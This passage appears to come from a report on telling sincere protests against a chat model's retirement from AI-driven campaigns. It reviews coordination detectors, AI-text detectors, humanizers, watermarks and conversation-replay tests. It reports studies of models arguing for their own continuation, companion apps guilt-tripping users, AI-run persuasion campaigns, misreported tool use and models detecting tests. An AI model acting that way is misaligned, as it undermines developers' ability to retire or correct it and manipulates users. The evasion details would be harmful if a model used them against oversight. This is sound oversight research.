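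This may be the most relevant result for a dispute over a chat model, because people who protest the model's retirement are likely to use it for writing. If Maria and several thousand others ask the model to tidy up their posts, the genuine protest could look almost as uniform as an AI-run campaign. The simulation probably exaggerates the effect, since real users also write posts without the model and have different things to say. The simulated campaign channels also published about 45 cover posts a day instead of ten, which made their coordination harder to detect. But the effect seems real, and it would be strongest for the most popular models.

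In the simulation, the detector also wrongly flagged some ordinary channels that had repeated the campaign's story. In each run where ordinary channels could see the campaign's posts, between 10 and 15 of them repeated its story in their own words. In the runs with paraphrased campaigns, such channels made up 11 of the roughly 65 ordinary channels wrongly flagged. A detector that compares meaning can thus mistake people persuaded by a campaign for part of the campaign itself, and model-induced protest could look to the developer like a network of false accounts.

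The campaigns in *TeleTwin* were artificial, and the invented channels had only two weeks of history. A real operator might buy accounts that are years old, which would make detection harder, or make careless mistakes, which would make it easier. The tests also used broadcast channels, and personal accounts may behave differently. The results are strong evidence that rewording defeats the older detectors, but the exact scores may not carry over to X or Reddit.

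### Signals that may survive rewording

None of the five detectors measures how accounts interact, which is probably harder to disguise than wording. A new account with no followers needs others to re-share its posts, and an operator can most easily recruit its own accounts to do this. The simulation by Orlando and colleagues showed that AI agents can reproduce the coordination patterns of real campaigns without direct human control. One such pattern is a group of accounts that mostly re-share each other's posts. If forty of the 10,000 accounts in a conversation re-shared posts at random, only about 0.4% of each one's re-shares would go to the other thirty-nine, so a much higher percentage would stand out. The operator could hide the pattern by having its accounts re-share each other less, but the campaign would then depend on strangers to spread it.

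Such mutual reinforcement is stronger evidence of coordination if it lasts. Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *MoltGraph*, offer a way to measure this using 30 days of data on 11,874 Moltbook agents. They record an episode whenever at least a set number of agents comment on or upvote the same item within a short window soon after it appears. They then link pairs of agents by how many episodes they shared. Of these episodes, 98.33% lasted less than a day, so an investigator who looks for one long burst will miss most of them. Repeated short bursts involving the same accounts are a better sign of coordination.

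Mukherjee and colleagues also report that posts with coordinated engagement received about 506% more interactions in their first five days than similar posts without it. Part of this difference comes from their definition, because they classified a post as coordinated when several agents interacted with it early on. They stress that nobody confirmed which agents were coordinating. They warn that a detector can look better than it is if researchers train and test it on data from the same weeks and communities, since real campaigns change over time.

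Accounts under common control may also change their arguments at the same time. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* suggests looking for synchronised changes in how accounts frame an issue, division of labour between them, and tasks that move to other accounts after a platform intervenes. For example, thirty accounts might argue for a week that the retirement will harm blind users. The developer then announces a fix for the screen reader, and by the next morning all thirty are talking about schools instead. The switch is suspicious even if their wording differs completely. A human campaign with a good press officer could do the same, so the next step is to look for a public message telling supporters to change the subject. The paper presents these ideas as a research agenda, and they still need testing.

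*Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* proposes comparing accounts with their own past behaviour. An account that posted about football for two years and now posts only about the retirement may have a new owner. But the Reddit users whom Lopez described changed in much the same way after their chatbots "awakened", and account theft probably doesn't explain most of those cases. A change in behaviour is a reason to look more closely at an account, but it isn't enough on its own for the developer to discount the account's posts.

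### Fans, unions and protest groups

People who want to change a decision normally coordinate. Unions hand out slogans, fan groups agree on a hashtag and a time to post, and protest groups ask everyone to post the same picture. Mukherjee and colleagues note that, in their data, fan communities can look just like manipulation. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* also discusses innocent explanations for its clusters, including social movements, website share buttons, and an app called Backfire Trump.

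A detector can flag a very large number of innocent people. Suppose that 50 of the 10,000 accounts in a shutdown protest belong to an AI, and a detector finds 80% of them. Against the hardest quiet campaign in *TeleTwin*, a detector with that success rate also flagged 16.6% of the genuine channels. At the same rates, the developer would get a list of 40 AI-run accounts and about 1,650 genuine ones. Against a loud campaign, the false positive rate was at most 0.3%, so the list would contain no more than about 30 genuine accounts. The developer needs to know whether its own case is closer to the quiet campaign or the loud one.

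These errors also affect some groups more than others. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis set the detector to catch the hardest quiet campaign, it flagged about 30% of the channels that offer alternative views on geopolitics, 2% of the Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. During the war with Iran, however, the detector that compares wording flagged 62.5% of the Israeli channels and 8% of the Palestinian and Arab ones. The Israeli figure is rough because there were only eight channels. Both detectors tended to flag groups whose members post similar things. In a shutdown protest, that might be a tightly knit group of companion users, whose posts a developer could already be inclined to dismiss.

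Accounts can also become synchronised simply because they all react to the retirement notice. Di Marco and colleagues call this organic synchronisation and cite viral trends, memes and hashtags as examples. The developer can allow for it by comparing the suspected accounts with a control group. The data on state-backed campaigns that Di Marco and colleagues use include ordinary accounts that posted the same hashtags at around the same time. The developer's control group could be other accounts that joined the protest that week. If the control accounts are just as synchronised, the notice alone is probably enough to explain the synchronisation.

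A petition's growth calls for the same caution, because nine thousand signatures in one hour could come from a script or from a streamer who mentioned the petition to a large audience. The developer should compare each jump with the times of news stories, campaign emails and popular posts. If a jump has no visible cause, it is worth recontacting a separate sample of the people who signed during it, although the cause could also be a message in a private group chat.

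Platforms avoid some of these problems by requiring evidence of deception as well as coordination before they act. Meta's rule targets false identities, so a union can ask its members to post the same sentence at noon without risking a takedown. The rule also doesn't cover real people who post under their own names because an AI asked them to. Olejnik and colleagues describe a related tactic, cyborg propaganda, in which human accounts post AI content that someone else has shaped centrally. A platform with a rule like Meta's could investigate thoroughly, truthfully report that it found no fake accounts, and still miss the AI's part in the protest.

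*A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) cites earlier work on sincere activists who become "unwitting agents" of state operations. These activists may appear in the same cluster as the operators' accounts because they share the same material, so the developer shouldn't discount a whole cluster just because some of its accounts are false.

Even a confirmed group of coordinated accounts may have had little influence. Di Marco and colleagues counted how many ordinary accounts reposted directly from coordinated ones, then compared this with the highest count the same number of accounts could have reached in the best possible positions. In 49,331 chains of reposts from the UK election, the coordinated accounts had little influence. Results varied for state-backed campaigns, and some groups did as well, by a related measure, as accounts at the centre of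 the network. If the coordinated accounts in a shutdown protest reached hardly anyone, the developer can discount them and treat the rest of the protest as largely independent of them.

### What platforms hold and who can get it

The evidence that would settle most of these doubts belongs to the platforms.

| Data | What it can show | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Public posts with times and links | Similar content and timing | Anyone the platform allows to collect them |
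| Full records of reposts and replies, including deleted ones | Which accounts keep boosting each other | The platform; outsiders have part of it |
| Registration, login and device records | Whether one operator controls many accounts | The platform |
| Records of who saw each post | Whether the campaign reached anyone | The platform |
| Times and connection data for signatures | Whether names arrived in bulk | The petition site, if it kept them |

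Public data can be misleading as well as incomplete. When one person reposted a tweet and a second person reposted it from them, the data Twitter gave researchers credited both reposts to the original author. Di Marco and colleagues therefore had to use repost paths that earlier researchers had estimated from who followed whom. In the raw data, an account that did much of the spreading might not stand out. Olejnik and colleagues add that outsiders often can't follow a campaign from one platform to another, and that important signals may become clear only after the campaign is over.

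Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives some researchers a right to data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They can ask a platform directly for public data. For non-public data, they must apply through a national regulator, belong to a research organisation, disclose their funding and be independent of commercial interests. The research must also concern systemic risks in the EU, which include harm to civic discourse. A covert campaign against a regulator's decision to shut down a model could plausibly count as such a risk.

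The developer of the model couldn't use this route because it has a commercial interest. A university team could, but it would probably struggle to get approval, receive the data and analyse them before a retirement six weeks away. Many petition sites are also too small for the rule to cover. The European Commission and national regulators have separate powers to demand data from the large platforms, but those powers are for checking whether a platform complies with the act.

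With six weeks to decide, the developer's most realistic option is to send the platform a list of suspicious accounts, explain what they have in common and ask it to check its registration and login records. The platform doesn't have to share what it finds, and it has some reason not to investigate thoroughly. Schroeder and colleagues point out that false accounts can inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue. They propose requiring companies to disclose promptly when they flag an account for coordinated inauthentic activity, with a way to correct mistakes. They also propose giving independent researchers access that protects users' privacy.

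## Testing whether an AI wrote the messages

While the developer waits for a platform to check its records, it can paste the letters and posts into an AI detector. It may want to know whether an AI wrote a particular letter, what share of the letters an AI wrote, or which model wrote them. These questions need different tests with very different error rates.

### Testing a single letter

Most detectors give a text a score and flag it if the score passes a threshold. Statistical detectors use a language model to measure how predictable each word is from the words before it. AI text tends to be more predictable, because a model writes by choosing likely words. Other detectors, such as the commercial product Pangram, are classifiers trained on large numbers of human and AI texts. A stricter threshold lowers the false positive rate (the share of human texts flagged), but it also lowers the true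 positive rate (the share of AI texts flagged).

The best commercial detectors now make few mistakes on long texts written entirely by a human or entirely by an AI. Epoch AI, a research institute, tested the June 2026 versions of three detectors on passages of about 500 words. The human passages all dated from before 2022. The detectors missed many more of the AI passages when the model had been shown five samples of an author's work and asked to imitate the style. An AI agent writing as forty different constituents would have good reason to vary its style in the same way.

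Operators can also put AI text through a "humanizer", a tool that rewrites it to avoid detection. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that the humanizer StealthGPT defeated the detector GPTZero about half the time or more but barely affected Pangram, another detector. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), a study of research abstracts, found that hardly any AI rewrites remained detectable after humanizing. Differences in the humanizers, the texts or the detector versions may explain why the results differ.

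Maria's letter is harder to classify because she wrote it and the model tidied it up. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* also tested human-written abstracts that an AI had lightly edited, and *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) cites a benchmark of human texts that an AI had rewritten.

| Text | Share flagged as AI | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Human passages | Pangram and GPTZero 0%, Originality.ai 4% | Epoch AI |
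| AI text from a simple prompt | 99–100% | Epoch AI |
| AI text imitating an author | Pangram 90%, GPTZero 89%, Originality.ai 82% | Epoch AI |
| Human text that an AI lightly edited | Pangram 64–80%, GPTZero 38–49% | *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* |
| Human text that an AI rewrote | Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT 15–31% | *Humanized but Still True?* |
| AI rewrites after a humanizer | Under 4% | *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* |

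Whether a detector flags Maria's letter therefore depends heavily on which one the official uses. The two statistical detectors that missed most of the rewritten human texts caught 91–94% of the texts that an AI wrote directly.

### Short messages and non-native writers

Many protest messages are only a sentence or two long, which is too short for most detectors. A statistical detector averages its evidence over the words in a text, and an average over few words varies more. A threshold that rarely catches human writers in long texts can therefore catch many of them in short ones. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, give a formula for this:

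$$\text{FPR}(n) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(z\sqrt{n/n_0}\right)$$

Here *n* is the length of the text in tokens (words or pieces of words), *n*₀ is the length the threshold was set for, *z* is 2.33 for a false positive rate of 1%, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A threshold that gives 1% false positives at 200 tokens gives about 12% at 50.

The formula assumes that human text is equally predictable on average at every length. This held for Binoculars, a freely available detector. With a threshold set for 5% false positives at 200 tokens, it flagged 29.4% of ten-token human texts. The assumption did not hold for a simpler detector, which flagged only 1%. Setting a separate threshold for each length corrects the false positive rate, but then Binoculars catches only 10.5% of AI texts at ten tokens and 59% at 200. Janga and Zhan suggest that a detector should return "not enough text" when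 it can't catch a useful share of AI texts at that length. Commercial detectors seem to do better. On passages under 50 words, Jabarian and Imas found false positive rates of at most 2.5% for Pangram and 3.3% for GPTZero, although the samples were small.

Detectors have a reputation for wrongly accusing people who write in a second language, mostly because of a 2023 test. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) recounts that Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers and found an average false positive rate of 61.3%. After an AI had actually reworded the essays, the detectors flagged only 11.6% of them on average.

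More recent results depend on the detector. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 detectors on manuscripts that non-native researchers had sent to an editing service. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, the false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Editing by a person raised one detector's rate from 25.2% to 31.6% and lowered another's from 16.7% to 7.6%, so a detector could classify a letter differently after a friend corrected the grammar.

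Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, used GPTZero on applications to an American master's programme and found no sign that it wrongly flagged international applicants more often. Those essays were 250 to 500 words long, which may have helped. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports a claim by Turnitin, which sells a detector, that the gap between native and non-native writers appears only in texts under 300 words. The same paper mentions anecdotal evidence that people and detectors mistake autistic writing for AI. A developer with users worldwide should therefore test its detector on short letters by non-native writers before relying on it.

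Requiring two detectors of different types to agree protects innocent senders better than using one. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran Binoculars and a free version of Pangram on 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022, when almost no AI text was online. Only 0.3% of the pages were flagged by both, about as many as expected if the detectors' errors were unrelated. But two detectors also disagree about a lot of text. Of 500 articles that Pangram had labelled as AI in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), GPTZero labelled 108 as human.

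### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden pattern that a developer builds into a model's output to recognise the text later. In a common design, a secret key splits the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words before the model chooses each word, and the model then picks green words more often than it otherwise would. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the key can detect it by counting the green words.

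Suppose half the vocabulary is green each time. A person who doesn't know the key will use green words about half the time, so the chance of 130 or more in a 200-word letter is less than one in 50,000. The chance of 13 or more in a 20-word comment, the same proportion, is about 13%. The false positive rate can therefore be calculated without a sample of human writing, but the test is weak on short texts.

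Watermarks are easy to remove or avoid. Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues point out in *Puppets or partners?* (2026) that small changes to the wording can disrupt the watermark's pattern, and that people can run openly downloadable models without any watermark. The test also works only if the developer added the watermark before the protest began. Since the developer is a party to the dispute, outsiders would want to run the test themselves or have someone independent do it. Even a perfect watermark couldn't distinguish the two versions of Maria's case.

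### Estimating the share of AI-written letters

A detector that is too unreliable to judge Maria can still be useful on a large body of letters, because its errors partly cancel out if someone has measured them. Suppose that the developer has 10,000 letters and a detector flags 41% of them. The flagged letters include AI letters that the detector caught and human letters that it flagged by mistake:

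$$\text{flagged} = \text{share} \times \text{TPR} + (1 - \text{share}) \times \text{FPR}$$

TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Solving for the share gives

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{flagged} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

| True positive rate | False positive rate | Estimated AI share when 41% are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 42% |
| 90% | 15% | 35% |
| 60% | 5% | 65% |

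With 10,000 letters, random sampling adds an error of only about one percentage point either way. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the two error rates, which can easily be wrong. A true positive rate of 60% would be unsurprising if many senders wrote their own letters and had a model polish them. If the formula gives a share above 100% or below zero, at least one of the rates must be wrong for these letters.

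Visokay and colleagues set their detection thresholds to give 1% false positives on standard test texts, but on real web pages from before 2022, the free version of Pangram flagged 4.5% of pages in English and 28.5% of bilingual ones. Its measured true positive rate on fully AI-written English text was 89.9% when they included test texts similar to its training data, and 72.5% when they excluded them. Using the higher figure would have understated the share of AI-written text by about 20%. For text in languages other than English, the true positive rate was 36%, which would be a serious problem with a protest like #keep4o, whose posts were in 38 languages.

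The developer could use their approach. A legislator's office probably has constituent letters from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Running the detector on those would give its false positive rate for this kind of writing. The developer could then have the model under review rewrite some of the old letters and write new ones from scratch, and see how many the detector catches.

Another way to estimate the share is to skip individual verdicts altogether. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, use a likelihood method that compares how often words appear in known human texts and known AI texts. It looks for the mixture of the two that would best explain the words in the new texts:

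$$\hat{\alpha} = \arg\max_{\alpha} \sum_i \ln\big[(1-\alpha)\,P(x_i) + \alpha\,Q(x_i)\big]$$

Here *α* is the AI share, and *P* and *Q* are the probabilities of text *xᵢ* under the human and AI word patterns. If a word such as "underscore" is ten times as common in AI text, a modest rise in its use across thousands of letters raises the estimate, although the word can't show whether any one letter was AI-written. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports tests of the method on consumer complaints written before ChatGPT. The method estimated an AI share of 1.8% when the true share was zero, and 4.6% when researchers had mixed in 2.5% AI text. An error of about two points matters little if the estimate is 40%. But the method needs examples of the kind of AI text it is meant to detect, and a newer model may favour different words.

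### How many genuine writers use AI

AI assistance is now common in writing unrelated to covert campaigns. The figures below aren't directly comparable, because some measure the share of text and others measure the share of documents or people.

| Writing | AI share | Period | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | 18% | August 2024 | Liang and colleagues |
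| Company press releases on Newswire | 24% | September 2024 | Liang and colleagues |
| United Nations press releases | 14% | Third quarter of 2024 | Liang and colleagues |
| Applicants who submitted at least one AI-written essay | 56% | 2025 admissions cycle | Isley and colleagues |
| Web pages containing AI-written or AI-edited text | 24% | August 2026 | Visokay and colleagues |

The consumer complaints are the closest to protest letters, since they come from people who are annoyed with a company and want an authority to act. The share of complaints written with AI was 19.9% in areas with below-median levels of college education, compared with 17.4% elsewhere. An official who threw out AI-written letters might therefore silence slightly more people from less educated areas. The complaint figures are two years old. Visokay and colleagues found that the share of web pages with AI text grew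 by 8.1 percentage points a year between January 2025 and August 2026, so the share of letters written with AI has probably grown too.

The applicants are a useful comparison because the programme had forbidden them to use AI and made them sign a statement that they hadn't, whereas constituents are free to use it when they write to a legislator. People protesting the loss of a chat model presumably use it more than most, and many will ask it for help with the letter. A sincere protest by these users would therefore probably include a high share of messages written with AI.

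A detector's flag is weak evidence of an AI-run campaign when many sincere writers also use AI. Suppose, as an invented example, that AI writes 95% of the letters in an AI-directed campaign, and that 60% of the letters in a sincere protest by devoted users also involve AI. A detector with a 90% true positive rate and a 5% false positive rate would flag about 86% of the campaign's letters and 56% of the protest's. A campaign letter is therefore only about 1.5 times as likely to be flagged as a protest letter. If only 2% of sincere writers used AI, as might have been true in early 2023, the same detector would flag 6.7% of their letters, and a campaign letter would be about 13 times as likely to be flagged.

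It would also be a mistake to multiply the 1.5 by itself for every flagged letter. A thousand flagged letters from one fan group aren't independent evidence, because one habit or one piece of advice in a chat group could explain them all. A low AI share would be somewhat better evidence, since it would make it less likely that an AI wrote most of the letters. But an operator might have used a humanizer, and people who write every word themselves can still be acting on a model's suggestion.

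Officials may discount AI-assisted letters without using a detector. Isley and colleagues found that admissions officers were better than chance at spotting AI-written essays but made many mistakes. The officers also gave lower ratings to essays they suspected were AI-written, even after the researchers allowed for quality. An office that wants to treat letters fairly should decide in advance whether AI assistance counts against them, and there is rarely a good reason for it to.

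### Real people posting AI-written variants

AI writing is more troubling in cyborg propaganda, where one organiser supplies it to thousands of people. In the process Kunst and colleagues describe, the organiser gives a campaign app one instruction, such as "oppose the retirement". A language model turns it into thousands of different posts, each adapted to the background and writing style of the person who will publish it. Users approve their posts with a couple of taps and publish them from their own accounts. Software tracks which posts do well, and the organiser uses the results to plan the next round.

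Companies already sell parts of this. Kunst and colleagues cite an investigation into LogiVote, a platform that writes unique comments for its users to post and has confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. Some of their other examples come from companies' promotional material, which is good evidence of what the companies sell but not of how well it works.

Rules aimed at bots and false identities, such as Meta's, miss cyborg propaganda because the accounts belong to real people. The messages also share no template that software could detect. The EU's AI Act requires organisations to disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, but it exempts text that a person has editorially reviewed, and Kunst and colleagues argue that a light human check might be enough to qualify. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from liability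 for what users post and provides no way to deal with an organised campaign by verified users.

People disagree about whether it is wrong for users to post AI-written messages as part of an organised campaign. Defenders compare it to workers pooling their influence in a union. A few thousand blind users who depend on a model could easily go unheard if each posted alone, and AI helps people who have an opinion but struggle to put it into words. Users can also read and change the text before they post it. Critics object that although users consent to each post, someone else chooses the subject, argument and timing, and the audience mistakes one organiser's message for the separate opinions of thousands of people.

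Kunst and colleagues set four conditions for accepting the favourable reading. Poor groups must be able to use the tools on similar terms to rich ones, participants must be able to see who is behind the instruction and who pays, participants must have a real chance to change the text, and the operator must be identifiable. They conclude that the commercial systems fail all four. The test seems right, but their evidence is too thin to show that every commercial system fails it. A fan group that publishes its name and instructions could meet most of the conditions, but a tool that reverses the sender's view, like the one the film producer tried, clearly doesn't.

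Even when cyborg propaganda is honest, it makes coordination harder for the developer to detect. When union members send identical postcards, anyone can see that they organised and judge the numbers accordingly. AI removes this clue by wording each person's message differently. If 5,000 people each post a different message from the same app, the developer can count 5,000 people who were willing to tap "post", but it shouldn't treat their arguments as 5,000 independent accounts of what the retirement would do.

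An AI could also take over the organiser's job. Kunst and colleagues describe an "autopilot" mode in which AI picks divisive issues and drafts the instructions with little human involvement. They also describe RentAHuman.ai, a website where AI systems can direct and pay people to do tasks. A model under review might not need a campaign app, because it already talks to each user separately and can tailor its writing to them. It could in principle produce thousands of different letters with the same message.

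### Which model wrote the letters?

Models have recognisable habits, such as favourite words and ways of organising an answer, which researchers together call a fingerprint. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) collected answers to 799 prompts from eight models in different families, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and trained a classifier on the answers' layout, grammar, word choice and meaning. It identified the right model 81% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) cites earlier work that reached 97.1% accuracy with five chat systems. Accuracy was still 88.9% after the researchers shuffled the words, so word choice must account for much of the fingerprint.

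Accuracy drops quickly in conditions closer to those of a protest. After Modarres and colleagues had another model paraphrase the answers and then removed formatting and punctuation, the classifier was right 56% of the time. With only 50 words of such text, it was right 22–27% of the time. The classifier also had trouble telling related models apart, scoring between 61% and 72% on pairs of Llama models, where guessing gives 50%. A developer may therefore struggle to tell whether the model it is retiring or its replacement wrote a letter.

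The task matters even more. In a test on unfamiliar prompts, the classifier identified the model for 95% of answers that gave an argument or advice, but for only 36% of answers that rewrote a supplied text. When the model only tidies up Maria's half-page, most of the words and structure are still hers, so the result is much harder to match than a letter the model wrote from scratch. A clear fingerprint is therefore some evidence that the model did more than correct the grammar, but Maria could have asked it for a complete draft.

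The classifier also has to choose from a fixed list of eight models, so it would attribute letters written by any other model to one of those eight. The developer should include as many plausible models as it can and test the classifier on real letters of known origin.

If these tests work and most of the letters match the model under review, another AI is less likely to have written them, and the developer has a good reason to check its own records. But devoted users would probably write with that model anyway, so a match is also consistent with a sincere protest. It may even count slightly against a hidden sponsor, who could have used any cheap model. A match would be more surprising in letters from people who say they have never used the model, or in letters that arrived before the retirement became public. Even then, someone else might have used the model to write them, and only records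 such as the conversations could show who proposed the letters.

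## Measuring how far a model moved its own users to protest

Conversation records can show what the model said to users like Maria, but not how many of them would have stayed quiet without its encouragement. The developer needs an experiment to find that out.

### What conversation records can show

The developer can start by finding every conversation that mentions the retirement and checking who brought it up. The check has to cover everything in the model's context, because the subject may have come from something the user never typed, such as a web page or a saved memory of an earlier chat. The developer can then count how often the model urged users to protest when they hadn't asked for help objecting, as in the second version of Maria's case.

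The counts mean little without a comparison. Suppose the model suggested a petition in 5,000 conversations about its retirement. That is half of them if there were 10,000 such conversations, but only 0.5% if there were a million. The developer should also check how often the model suggests petitions to people who are upset about something else, like the closure of a library. If the rates are similar, the model probably just tends to help people complain, whatever the subject.

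Software can also compare the model's drafts with public letters and posts, looking for the same overlapping runs of words that reveal templates. If the draft is older than the public letter, the wording probably came from the model, but if the letter is older, the user may have pasted it in for editing. A match doesn't show that the sender would have kept quiet without the draft.

Staff may not need to read millions of private conversations, which would be a serious intrusion. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for signs that the AI could distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. A model then summarised groups of similar conversations without identifying anyone. The ratings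 were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, which is a fairly lenient standard on a four-level scale.

Sharma and colleagues weren't looking for protests, but they found some similar behavior. Some users asked for word-for-word personal messages and appeared to send them unchanged, and a few came back to say the message "wasn't me". The researchers found signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million. They consider their figures a lower bound, because people often don't return to the chat to report what they did. A study of petitions would have the same gap, because the log may contain the link the model gave Maria but not whether she signed.

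Privacy rules also limited the researchers to examining one conversation at a time. If a model gradually led a user toward a petition over twenty evenings, each conversation might look harmless. User ratings wouldn't reveal the problem either, since users gave a thumbs-up to the more worrying conversations more often than average.

### Replaying the conversations

The developer can't tell from the logs whether a different model would have said the same things, but it could run a replay test to find out. It would take conversations in which users mention the retirement, cut each one off just before the model answers, and have both a preserved copy of the model and a comparison model write the next reply. Graders who don't know which model wrote which reply would then count the replies that urge the user to act.

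OpenAI already uses much the same method to predict how a new model will behave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They had a newer model write the next reply in old conversations and used another model to grade the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the predicted rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be predicted as 15 or about 7.

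Some errors were much larger. GPT-5.4 sometimes used a browser tool as a calculator and presented this as a search, a behavior called calculator hacking. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors seem to have come from differences between the test setup and the real service. A developer that wants to run a replay test later should therefore preserve the model's standing instructions, memory features and tools as well as its weights. It can check the setup by replaying the model's own old conversations and seeing whether the rate matches the logs.

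A model is unlikely to recognise a replay test as a test, which is a big advantage over an invented scenario. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and almost 100% of traditional evaluations. This matters if the developer suspects that the model behaves better when it detects a test.

The developer should also replay each conversation, replacing the model's retirement with that of an unrelated product. The invented results below use 10,000 replies per cell. Each model's "own retirement" version of the conversation names that model.

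| Replies that urge the user to act | Own retirement | Retirement of an unrelated app |
|---|---|---|
| Model under review | 8% | 7% |
| Comparison model | 3% | 3% |

Here the model under review urges action far more often than the comparison model does, but almost as often for an unrelated app as for itself. Its rate is only one percentage point higher for its own retirement (95% interval roughly 0.3 to 1.7 points). Most of the problem would be a general habit of encouraging protest, which the developer could expect to cause trouble in other disputes. If the figure for the unrelated app were 3%, the model would be treating its own retirement as a special case, although it could still be imitating stories about threatened AIs.

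OpenAI warns that its method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Selecting conversations about the retirement makes such rare behaviour easier to measure. If one message in 2,000 mentions the retirement and the model urges action in 1% of its replies to those messages, the overall rate is one in 200,000, but a sample of 10,000 relevant messages would contain about a hundred cases.

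Influence that builds up slowly is harder to measure. Williams and colleagues replay a single reply, and in preliminary experiments they found no meaningful improvement from simulating more. That may not hold for persuasion, where the model can try again after the user hesitates. The old conversation can also bias the comparison, because if the model under review has already spent ten messages calling its retirement an injustice, the comparison model may do the same. The developer could cut the conversations off at the first mention of the retirement, but then it would miss the kind of long relationship in which the spiral personas developed.

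### Published tests that come close

Several published tests measure parts of this behaviour, but none of those described here counts how often a model asks its users to protest its own retirement. *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, a clinical assessment of GPT models, compared GPT-4o with two newer OpenAI models by sending each the same scripted messages and scoring 2,100 replies. Average empathy scores were nearly identical, between 8.73 and 8.83 out of 10, although protesters had complained that the newer models were colder. The scripted user never reacted to the model's replies, and the scoring software, which belongs to the first author's company, still needs checking against human experts. But the study shows that outsiders can compare a retired model with its successors as long as the developer keeps selling access to both.

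*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes a longer test, in which an AI auditor talks with a model for up to eight turns about its shutdown or replacement and a judge scores the conversation for self-preservation from 1 to 10. In one conversation, the model played a university help-desk assistant during an account migration. The user repeatedly asked for a short incident note and said they didn't want a pitch, but the model kept recommending that the university keep it available. The judge scored the conversation 8. This shows that a grader can identify such advocacy even when the model neither refuses nor lies, but not how common the behaviour is, because the researchers had trained the model to value its own continued operation.

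Commercial models also differ widely in how often they argue for themselves. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) gave 23 models the benchmark scores of an AI system and a slightly better replacement. Each model judged the same case twice, once as the system in use and once as the proposed replacement. The study measured how often a model favored itself both times, by recommending that the old system be kept when it was the old system and replaced when it was the new one. The rate was above 40% for 13 of the models. It was 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it rose from 20.3% for GPT-5.1-Chat to 61.3% for GPT-5.2-Chat, so a developer can't assume that a test of one model applies to the next version.

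Migliarini and colleagues interpret these reversals as self-preservation, but a model that fully adopts whatever role it is assigned would produce them too. Their results are better evidence that a model's advice about its own replacement can be biased than that the model wants to survive. The bias was strongest when the replacement was less than two percentage points better. Many real retirements may be similarly close, and a model can then give plausible reasons to object.

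Some companion apps respond to a user's goodbye in a way that looks even more like an appeal for support. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had software pose as a user, chat briefly and say goodbye 200 times in each of six apps. In five of them, an average of 37% of the replies used tactics to keep the user there, such as making them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss, with rates ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did this.

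The same researchers then tested whether such replies work. They had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. Participants sent an average of 0.23 more messages after a polite farewell, and 3.6 more when the companion said it had one more thing to tell them. The researchers also read 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In about three-quarters of them, the participants kept replying but repeated that they wanted to leave. Staying for a few more messages is a much smaller step than signing a petition, though, and general-purpose chat models may not make such appeals at all.

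### Measuring the effect with a holdout group

An AI can get people to sign petitions, at least when someone tells it to. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues ran two experiments with 14,779 British adults (*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, 2026). Participants talked with an AI about either a real petition or a neutral topic, and they counted as signing only if they entered a name and email address on a separate site. The persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

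The conversations increased signing mainly among people who already supported the cause, but changed opinions mainly among those who didn't. Across models and prompts, the researchers found no correlation between how much a conversation changed opinions and how much it increased signing. A developer that surveyed only its users' opinions about the retirement could therefore miss most of the model's influence. As in the persuasion experiments described earlier, the researchers paid the participants and instructed the AI to persuade them, so these percentages are weak evidence of what a model would achieve unprompted.

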